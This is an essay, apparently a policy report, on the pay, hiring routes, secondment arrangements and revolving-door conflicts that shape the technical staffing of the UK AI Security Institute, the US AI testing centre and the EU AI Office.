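British departments normally have to fill civil-service jobs on merit after a fair and open competition. This can take months, but the people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission enforces the rule on open competition and can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the civil service justify them or the job is part of a government employment scheme.

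In 2024 the institute and the Commission began to pilot "class approvals", each covering a type of appointment. The institute may use them only for certain kinds of role and only if candidates go through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission allowed a small number of hires at first, raised the limit once the institute had improved its reporting, and has since offered class approvals to other public bodies. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for more senior posts.

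These conditions partly answer the worry that managers given more discretion will hire their friends. It is harder to tell whether the scheme has made hiring much faster, because the Commission gives neither the number of people hired this way nor the time it took, and it is describing its own scheme. It also presents exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so some recruits may have to leave or compete for a permanent job when that period ends.

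Class approvals, like the US direct-hire authority, do not affect pay, and the technical allowance does not let the institute hire without a competition.

The institute may also be able to hire people of any nationality, an advantage that costs nothing, while the US centre employs only US citizens. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco, leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Visa filings show that OpenAI and Anthropic hire many foreigners, whom the US centre could not employ until they became citizens.

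### Who came to London, and who has left

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all, but may have counted only technical staff, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

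Many of the institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026.

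Irving's essay *Reflections on AISI* (2026) helps explain why a senior researcher would accept such terms. When he left DeepMind in December 2023, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise policymakers, because he thought most of the research he cared about needed a lab's scale and access to models. He now calls this "a bad take". Labs remain the easiest place for work that needs very large training runs or full access to the newest models' internals. But he came to think safety teams at the labs follow a fairly narrow set of strategies, and that independent groups can try others.

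He also gained influence quickly. In his first few days he helped word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Over two years he moved from specialised research to advising most of the institute's research teams, and he found that officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results. The essay does not mention pay. It is partly a recruitment pitch, inviting other research directors to apply for his job, so readers should expect a glowing account.

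Irving announced in the same essay that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco area, start a non-profit for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), and continue advising the institute. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

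The institute has also changed directors. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, only in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Within about six months, the institute lost, or learned it would lose, its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and its interim director. Irving and Leung did not go to a frontier lab, and more money would probably not have kept Irving in London if his family needed to be in California. But these are the institute's most visible people, and their reasons for leaving may differ from those of a 28-year-old engineer with an offer from Anthropic.

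The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, gives some evidence about the rest of the staff. The job covers retention, the technical allowance and "non-standard reward approaches", which the advert describes as top priorities for the director and chief technology officer. It pays £44,620, with no technical allowance. The institute would be unlikely to create a job to work on pay and retention if it were content with what it pays. However, the advert does not show that many people are leaving, and the institute does not seem to have published a turnover rate.

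The institute could afford to pay more. If its 100 technical staff earn £110,000 on average, their salaries cost £11 million a year, a sixth of its £66 million budget. A 50% rise for all of them would then cost another £5.5 million before pensions. The government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The main limits on the institute's pay are therefore the rules and ministers' reluctance to defend salaries far above their own.

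### The US centre's three names

The US centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the Commerce Department. It also began with well-known recruits. Despite the federal pay ceiling, Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, became its head of AI safety in April 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*).

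Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, announced her departure in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. NIST had no permanent head at the time (Fortune, 2025). That month, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Agencies can dismiss these recent recruits more easily than other staff, and an institute little more than a year old probably had few employees who were not on probation. Axios called the institute "gutted" before the dismissals had taken place, so the word may have been premature.

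NIST as a whole lost more than 700 positions in the first year of Trump's second term, largely through resignations and other voluntary departures, according to CyberScoop (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory, which does related work on testing and standards, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

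The changes of director were more damaging than the changes of name. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. NIST's director took over in the meantime and was still acting head in November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

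The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

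### How many people $10 million can employ

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press reports that this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Meanwhile, the centre's work has grown, as the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, including security research, tests of models for national security risks and analysis of foreign competitors.

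The think tank IFP estimated in 2026 what these tasks would cost. It assumed that each employee would earn $195,200, the General Schedule ceiling in 2025, and cost about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing power. This is only an illustration, because neither NIST nor the Commerce Department seems to publish the centre's headcount.

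IFP concluded that the centre would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million for all of it. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, brought the centre's annual funding to about $15 million. That period ended on 30 September 2026. That day, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring, perhaps partly because the loan had ended. One team still accepted researchers through a National Academies fellowship programme.

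The administration could find more money for the centre without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion and that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of it. The White House's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget by $17 million, to $27 million. NIST could cover that increase with about 2% of the money it is free to move, though other laboratories would get less.

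### What pay explains and what politics explains

Pay makes recruitment harder for the US centre. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. Like the staff in London, he spoke of "tours of duty". IFP expects senior researchers and team leaders would need salaries above the General Schedule ceiling. NIST can already offer some of them senior scientific posts that pay up to $228,000.

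Federal pay was no better in 2024, when the centre recruited Christiano. The pay ceiling has moved only slightly since then, so it cannot explain why a director lasted a few days, why the centre stopped publishing, or why officials who worked for NIST began to answer to the White House. The growth in lab pay since 2024 may well have persuaded some staff to leave. The Associated Press reports departures without giving reasons, and nobody has published a count of how many people went to a lab, objected to the new leadership or wanted a more secure job.

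Politics also raises the salary an overseer must offer to recruit researchers. The British institute advertises the freedom to publish, direct access to the prime minister's office and the chance to do long-term research. A recruit to the US centre in late 2026 could not be sure of publishing anything, or of who would be in charge a few months later. Because the US centre offers less of what researchers value, it would need a larger pay-scale exemption than the British institute to attract the same people.

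Some people told the Associated Press that the centre's move towards the White House might give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials might soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen. A better-funded centre that didn't publish its findings might still be useful to the president, but it would be less useful to Congress or other countries, and less attractive to researchers who want their work to be public.

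Rishi Sunak created Britain's institute, which has since worked under two prime ministers from the other main party. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that housed it. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the reorganisation would take a year, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. Three months later the government promised the institute more money. Ministers have kept supporting its work through these changes, whereas the US centre has lacked that support.

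The comparison covers only two bodies, which differ in more than politics and pay. London has fewer competing frontier labs than San Francisco, and the British institute can recruit worldwide. Still, the two pay ceilings are within about $2,000 of each other, so something else must explain most of the difference between a team of about 100 and one that cannot hire.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand documents from the companies that develop them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute has no regulatory power, and labs work with the US centre voluntarily.

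In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. It has recruited technology specialists mainly as contract agents, who have fixed-term contracts and are paid on the same scale as contract staff across the EU institutions. That scale was not designed for AI researchers. EU staff pay a European tax instead of national income tax, so their salaries are worth more than the same gross pay elsewhere, but the advantage is small compared with the shares that labs give their staff. It is not clear how many of the office's technical posts are vacant.

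| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pay ceiling | £145,000 (about $195,000), except senior leaders | $197,200, or up to $228,000 in senior scientific posts | EU contract-agent scale |
| Hiring route | Open competition or class approvals, with some posts open to any nationality | Federal hiring of US citizens, with no open posts in September 2026 | Mainly fixed-term contracts for technologists |
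| Technical staff | About 100 | Unknown, but the budget would cover about 28 people | Unknown, within a total of more than 125 in 2025 |
| Budget | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Legal powers over labs | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines through the Commission |

The lack of experts will probably affect the EU office differently from the other two. A lab that disagrees with the British institute can ignore it, but one facing a fine will hire lawyers and its own experts to attack the evidence. The Commission then needs people who can defend a technical judgment in court, possibly years after the test, when staff on fixed-term contracts may have left.

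### Proposals to raise American pay

Existing rules limit how much bonuses can raise pay. Salvador and colleagues explain that an agency can pay an employee a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. But bonuses also count towards the cap on total pay, which is $253,100 in 2026. For someone at the General Schedule ceiling, a 25% bonus brings the total to $246,500, so OPM's approval for a larger bonus could add at most $6,600.

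Salvador and colleagues therefore suggest that OPM should grant AI jobs "critical position pay", which lets an agency exceed the cap for specific posts. OPM's $400,000 exception for some national security posts shows that the government is willing to pay that much. A Brennan Center lawyer quoted by the Associated Press says the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter. CAISI might be able to claim some of those posts on that basis, but there has been no announcement that it will get any.

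The think tank's other proposal is a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme, which would need a new law. It would copy a power that Congress gave the Pentagon in 2003 to hire a limited number of experts outside the normal procedure and pay them above the usual range. Each agency could appoint up to 20 people, which is few for a large department but might cover most of CAISI's technical team.

The main bill in Congress deals more with the centre's budget and legal status than with salaries. A Commerce Secretary set up the centre, and another could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person,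 $20 million would pay for about 57 people. Congress would still have to approve the money each year, because an authorisation only sets out what it may spend.

Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He proposed $100 million and an amendment to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat support a larger budget, and OpenAI has asked for one. In July Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

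IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take money from companies and philanthropists to pay for fellowships and other projects at the centre. This would get around the centre's small budget and some federal hiring limits. But it could leave the centre relying on people whose stipends come from the labs they test, unless the foundation refused the labs' money. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

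## Can staff lent by the labs fill the gap without compromising the overseer?

Secondment can avoid the hardest part of the pay gap, because a researcher on loan may be able to keep her lab shares while she works for the government. But those shares would give her a reason to favour the lab. Britain's takeover regulator has had a similar conflict for decades, because its head is usually on loan from an investment bank. However, it deals with many rival firms, whereas an AI overseer would borrow staff from the few companies it supervises. Borrowed staff could safely teach an overseer how to test models, but they should not run it or judge the labs.

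### How a loan works

In a typical secondment, the employee keeps her contract with her firm while a public body directs her daily work. The firm may keep paying her and bill the public body, or she may take unpaid leave and draw a government salary. Either way, she expects to return to a manager who will decide her next promotion and may remember how she treated the firm while she was away.

A secondee also needs confidential information to do her job. A tester needs access to unreleased models, and a security inspector may learn how a lab protects them from theft. Competitors would want to know both, and she will still remember what she saw when she returns to her own lab. A lab might therefore share less with an overseer that has a rival's staff working for it. Britain's AI Security Institute already receives no information about how companies train the leading models, according to The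 New York Times, and it has no power to demand any.

The institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It does not seem to have published how many are formally on secondment, or from where. Geoffrey Irving, its best-known recruit from a lab, had left Google DeepMind permanently. A "tour of duty" at the institute may be as short as a secondment, but someone who has resigned from a lab no longer has to please it as an employer.

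### Routes into the US government

US law offers several ways to borrow experts, though none suits a civilian AI overseer well. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies temporarily borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profits, and share the cost with the lending institution. Salvador and colleagues explain that the Act does not cover companies, so an overseer could use it to borrow a computer science professor, and perhaps an evaluator from a group like METR, but not an engineer from OpenAI.

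A lab engineer could instead keep her job and become a special government employee, working for the government for up to 130 days a year, half of a normal working year. She might test models for the overseer on Monday and train them for her employer on Thursday. Salvador and colleagues want to build a reserve of such technologists, starting with the Pentagon. The arrangement could suit a military office that needs occasional advice, but an inspector who still works for one lab would have little credibility with the others.

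The Pentagon also has an exchange programme that brings in company staff for fixed terms. Salvador and colleagues recommend that Congress extend the programme to the US testing centre, which cannot use it now.

The newest route is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It aims to recruit cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one to two years. Most are early in their careers and earn about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM assesses candidates, and agencies choose whom to hire. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the scheme focuses on modernising government computer systems, although testing frontier models would fit its aims.

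About 30 companies support the Tech Force, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and xAI. They can nominate employees to take unpaid leave and serve as managers. The scheme is recruiting more than 100 such managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). But FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (May 2026) reports that the director put the number in the pipeline at "15 plus" and that none had started. That is about one candidate for every two partner companies. If five frontier labs lent people at the same rate, an overseer would get two or three. The labs might lend more readily to a body that supervises them, but their eagerness would be a reason for caution.

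Ordinary recruitment has been slow too. About 500 engineers were at work by mid-November, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding.

| US route | Who can come | Length | Main drawback for an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, research centres and some non-profits | Temporary | Excludes the labs |
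| Special government employee | Private-sector staff who keep their jobs | Up to 130 days a year | The person still works for a lab |
| Pentagon exchange | Company staff | Fixed term | Open only to the Pentagon |
| Tech Force fellow | Mostly early-career technologists | One to two years | Little experience of frontier models |
| Tech Force manager | Partner companies' staff on unpaid leave | One to two years | Few so far, and they keep their company shares |

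### What the conflict rules allow

Section 208 of the US criminal code bars federal employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. Someone on leave from Google would probably break it by helping to decide whether a Google model was safe to release. The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the matter.

Section 209 bars outsiders from paying a federal employee for her government work, and both the payer and the recipient can go to prison. A lab therefore cannot lend an engineer to an ordinary federal job and top up her government salary to match her old one. The ban does not cover special government employees, who serve for up to 130 days a year, so a lab could keep paying an engineer in that role.

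OPM needed to know whether shares counted as a top-up. Restricted stock units normally lapse when someone resigns, but some companies let them keep vesting during a period of leave. The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that Tech Force staff on leave could generally keep their units.

The lawyers based their answer on a hypothetical employee. In December 2024 his company promises him shares that vest every quarter for three years, provided only that he remains employed. In January 2026 he takes a year's unpaid leave to work for an agency, so four of the twelve instalments vest while he is in government. The lawyers reasoned that he had earned the shares through earlier work, on terms the company had fixed before anyone discussed the Tech Force. He would have received them even had he taken leave for another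 reason. They therefore saw no "intentional, direct link" between the shares and his government job.

The opinion leaves in doubt whether a company could lawfully make a new grant during the loan, or give an employee a discretionary award around the time it nominated him. Staff on public service should get no better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave.

The opinion's assumptions fit an AI overseer badly. Its hypothetical employee works on technology projects, makes no policy and stays out of anything that affects his company, which is large, listed and diversified. The lawyers did not consider start-ups or top executives. A model tester's findings could delay a launch, and a company such as Anthropic depends on the models that the overseer would test. The opinion does not rule out such a loan, but a lab that disliked a finding would have plenty of grounds for a challenge.

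The shares could easily matter more to her than the salary. The researcher in the earlier illustration, for example, would receive $3 million of shares if she stayed at her lab for two more years. If she could spend those years on leave at an overseer, she would collect $1.5 million a year in shares on top of a salary of at most $197,200. No pay-scale exemption now in use comes close to that. But a 15% fall in the lab's share price would cost her about $225,000 a year, more than her government salary.

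Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in George W. Bush's White House, where he served. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Fortune (2026) that guardrails would limit the conflicts, for example by keeping people from industry out of purchasing decisions. An overseer would find it harder to give lent staff tasks that pose no conflict, because most of its work affects the labs.

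The officials who run a secondment scheme can have conflicts too. *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, a complaint by the ethics watchdog CREW, says that in June 2026 Kupor reported selling at least $1.7 million of Robinhood shares. He had promoted Tech Force while he owned the shares, and Robinhood is one of the scheme's partners. The complaint asks for an investigation and does not prove that he broke any rule.

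### Selling the shares instead

A recruit who sells her shares and resigns from the lab has a much weaker conflict of interest, but many recruits will not want to do this. Salvador and colleagues say AI experts often hesitate to join the government because they would have to give up most of their equity.

Under section 1043 of the US tax code, an official who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax. She must get a certificate before the sale and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. If she sold shares for $10 million that had cost her almost nothing, and the tax rate was 20%, she could keep about $2 million invested that she would otherwise have to pay in tax right away. She would owe the tax when she sold the new investments. Special government employees cannot use this relief, and it does not help with unvested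 shares.

It also cannot replace the gains she might have made by keeping her shares. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, gave up that chance when he sold his Anthropic stake. He told The New York Times that the decision wasn't trivial because he had a mortgage. By May 2026 the newspaper was reporting that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, about 225 times its value of roughly $4 billion in early 2023. Hogarth's loss can't be calculated from that multiple, because the size of his stake and the price he got for it are not public, and new investors dilute the holdings of earlier ones.

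Recusal would have worked poorly for him. The institute has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude, so a chair who left the room whenever Claude came up would have missed some of the institute's most important discussions. If he had stayed and kept the shares, a favourable report on Claude would have looked suspicious even if the testers had done everything properly. An engineer who writes testing software can avoid one company's affairs much more easily, so the case for selling shares is strongest for the most senior people.

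Appearances matter in British rules as well. The *Conflicts of Interest Policy* of the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, covers outside interests that people might reasonably think affect an official's impartiality. Unvested shares in a company under inspection would surely meet that test.

### Why bankers can police takeovers

The UK Takeover Panel makes sure shareholders are treated fairly and equally when someone tries to buy their company. Its executive, which handles the daily work, mixes permanent employees with people on loan from law firms, investment banks and other organisations, according to the Takeover Panel's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024). The executive is usually led by an investment banker on secondment. Omar Faruqui came from Barclays in 2024, when Ian Hart went back to UBS. Derek Shakespeare arrived from Deutsche Bank in August 2026 for a two-year term, as the Takeover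 Panel (2026) had announced in May.

Law firms lend partners too. The Lawyer's *Clifford Chance partner named new secretary of Takeover Panel* (2017) describes one secondee replacing another, Simon Wood of Addleshaw Goddard. The In-House Lawyer's *The Takeover Panel* reports that Wood, back at his firm, chaired a conference session on dealing with the Panel. The firms get back someone who knows how the regulator works, which presumably helps explain why they keep lending.

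Conflicts of interest are manageable for the Takeover Panel's director general because many banks and law firms compete to advise on bids. Bidders made 57 firm offers in the year to March 2025 (Hamilton, 2025, *The Takeover Panel 2024 / 2025 Annual Report and Accounts are published*). If his own bank worked on one in ten, he could stand aside from about six and still handle the other 51. Most bids are also over within months, so he can see many through before he returns to his bank.

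A secondee has limited room to do favours, because the Panel publishes its rules and a party that dislikes a ruling can ask a separate committee to review it, then appeal to an independent board. Nobody who has served on the committee that writes the rules may sit on the one that hears disputes. Banks also advise both bidders and targets, so a bank that benefits from a lenient ruling this month may suffer from the same leniency next month. This gives banks some interest in consistent rules.

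Seconded leaders have pursued difficult cases. Under Hart, the executive brought proceedings against managers of MWB Group, who had secretly raised their side's stake above 50% in 2010 without making the required offer to the other shareholders. Three of the managers had to pay compensation of up to £33 million plus interest. But MWB was not a big bank, so the case doesn't show how a seconded banker would treat his own industry. In *Marriage guidance*, a profile of an earlier director general, Power remarked that outsiders could easily dismiss the Panel as a relic of the City's old boys' network.

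### What changes with a handful of labs

Suppose an AI overseer supervises five labs and divides its time equally among them. A secondee who stays out of her own employer's cases can still do 80% of the work, but her employer has a stake in the other labs' cases too. If the overseer delays a Google model by three months, OpenAI has three months to win over Google's customers, so a secondee from OpenAI would have a reason to be hard on Google. She would also have a reason to be lenient, because the overseer might apply the same standard to OpenAI's next model. Nobody could tell from her verdict whether either motive had influenced it.

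A bank not involved in a takeover seldom gains or loses much from the Takeover Panel's ruling, whereas AI labs compete directly, so nearly every case about one lab might affect the others. This difference matters more than the number of firms alone, because recusal only works if people can tell which cases affect a secondee's employer.

The other protections are also weaker. A lab's dealings with its overseer continue from one model to the next, rather than ending after a few months. A secondee could help set a testing standard and then return to the lab to build the next model that has to meet it. The Takeover Code has also been used and amended for more than fifty years, whereas rules on how thoroughly to test a frontier model are new. More therefore depends on the tester's judgment, and an appeal body would have less to check it against.

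### When a former employer is enough

Even someone who has left a lab can seem too close to it. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the US testing centre, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. According to the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when Fall was selected. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

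The Washington Post reported Burns's departure as a dismissal. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's account, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company. Anthropic had by then refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. This conflict makes the Post's explanation plausible, but the department did not confirm it. In August a Democratic congressman wrote to the department to ask about the removals of both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026).

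None of these accounts mentions shares. If the Post is right, the administration objected to where Burns had worked, and neither recusal nor selling stock would have answered that objection. A secondee would be more exposed to it because she would still be a lab employee. The same administration welcomes managers from OpenAI and xAI into the Tech Force. An overseer that relied on lent staff could therefore be limited to borrowing from labs the White House likes.

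### Which safeguards would help

Borrowing staff from several labs stops any one of them from dominating the team, and people from rival firms can catch each other's mistakes. It helps less on questions where the labs agree. For example, they may all prefer cheap tests. It also requires all of them to take part. If one lab refuses, or the government shuts it out, its competitors' employees will judge it with none of its own people present.

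At a minimum, the overseer would have to bar secondees from working on matters involving their own employer, which section 208 more or less requires in the United States. To deal with rivalry between labs, it would also have to keep secondees out of decisions about any lab.

The labs could also pay into a common fund, from which the overseer would pay every secondee on the same scale. No lab could then use salary to reward or punish an employee while she was on loan. In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorise the payments as a levy, so that the money became government pay and avoided the ban on private top-ups. For example, 20 secondees at $460,000 each, Anthropic's average cost per employee without stock, would cost $9.2 million a year. That is nearly the whole budget of the US centre, but a small expense for five labs to share.

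A common fund would still leave the secondee with her shares and a job to return to, and it would not end suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a White House adviser had hired staff who favoured policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and those staff had ties to a non-profit that had received money from a major Anthropic investor, and some people called that a conflict of interest even though the link to the company was indirect.

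A lab could let the secondee's shares vest early so that she could sell them before she started. Her findings would then no longer affect the value of what she owned. The Office of Legal Counsel approved an agreement of this kind in 2002, for a company that had made similar ones with other former employees. But the lab would have to give perhaps millions of dollars to someone about to join its overseer. She might feel grateful, and the lab would have little reason to do it unless it expected her back.

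Secondees' duties matter at least as much as how they are paid. A lab engineer can teach the overseer's staff how to draw out a model's abilities, write testing software and practise on openly available models. She can do this without seeing a rival's secrets or judging any company. Australia's takeover regulator limits its borrowed staff in a similar way. The Takeovers Panel's *Our structure* describes an executive of up to seven public servants (including the chief executive and the senior lawyers) and no more than two lawyers on loan. The Tech Force, by contrast, borrows managers from companies to lead teams of junior government staff.

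An overseer could also lend its own people to the labs. OPM is interested in such exchanges, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends them. The employee would remain on the public payroll and bring back knowledge of how a lab works, though the lab might persuade her not to return.

Either kind of exchange would involve few people. To keep 20 secondees on two-year terms, an overseer would have to find ten new ones every year, and their knowledge of the newest systems would start going out of date as soon as they arrived. The labs also have an incentive to keep their best researchers and send people they can spare. An overseer with a technical team of 100 would still have to recruit the other 80 itself, including everyone who passes judgment on a lab.

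## What happens when an overseer's staff leave for the companies?

US patent examiners approve more applications from firms that later hire them. But SEC lawyers who go on to defend companies against the SEC tend to get tougher results before they leave. The prospect of a job in industry can therefore make an official softer or harsher, depending largely on what her next employer gains from her decisions. An AI overseer looks more like the patent office, because many of its testers could later work for the labs whose models they test. The overseer could make them wait before joining a lab, but a one-year wait might cost a recruit as much as doubling her salary would give her.

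### How a future job could change conduct

An evaluator who hopes to join Google DeepMind next year might stop early when testing its new model for hacking skills, or describe an alarming result mildly, to avoid annoying people who could hire her. This can happen without anyone offering her a deal. Economists who study the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, in either direction) call this behaviour rent-seeking or quid pro quo. If it is common, staff who leave for industry should have been more lenient before they left than colleagues who stayed, especially towards the firms that hired them.

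She might instead work late to find a flaw that DeepMind's own testers had missed, because that would show how good she is. If this "human capital" hypothesis is right, the people who leave will have been tougher than those who stayed. A related idea, "regulatory schooling", is that officials favour complicated rules because companies will then pay more for people who understand them.

The prospect of a company job affects officials differently depending on why the company hires. If it wants technical knowledge, an official has a reason to learn more, but if it wants access to her old colleagues, she has a reason to avoid upsetting anyone. Even the incentive to learn may skew an AI overseer's work, because an evaluator who wants labs to notice her may prefer a spectacular demonstration to a dull check of who can copy a model's files.

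### SEC lawyers, bank supervisors and executives

The best-known study of officials' conduct before they left is by deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. Counting wins would have shown little because 93% of the cases settled, so the researchers looked at the damages, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

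In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained higher damages than those who did not. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. An increase from the median to the 75th percentile on the researchers' measure of this specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may have been more valuable in both groups.

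Better lawyers may win more and get better offers, although the researchers tried to control for that. More importantly, they could see only cases the SEC had filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so most safely by never bringing a case, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but took no action against. Four years later, in *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

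Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a much larger sample with less detail on each person. They collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former US bank regulators from a networking website and compared their moves between 1988 and 2013 with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left for the private sector while their agency was being strict. Slightly more left than at other times, and many more people joined the regulators. That fits regulatory schooling better than quid pro quo, but the researchers call the test somewhat naïve, and I would put little weight on it. Banks under orders need people who understand the orders, so they may hire more regulators however strict those regulators had been.

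In the same CVs, the median regulator stayed six years, but those with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Departures to the private sector also rose in good economic times, so an AI overseer hiring highly educated people during an AI boom should plan for short stays.

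Company results after a hire give a third kind of evidence. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives or board members between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement. Investors might have expected the firms to gain either expertise or favours. But in the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets. This did not happen when they hired from an agency that did not regulate them. The firms seem to have wanted help managing risk, perhaps because the regulator had told them to get it.

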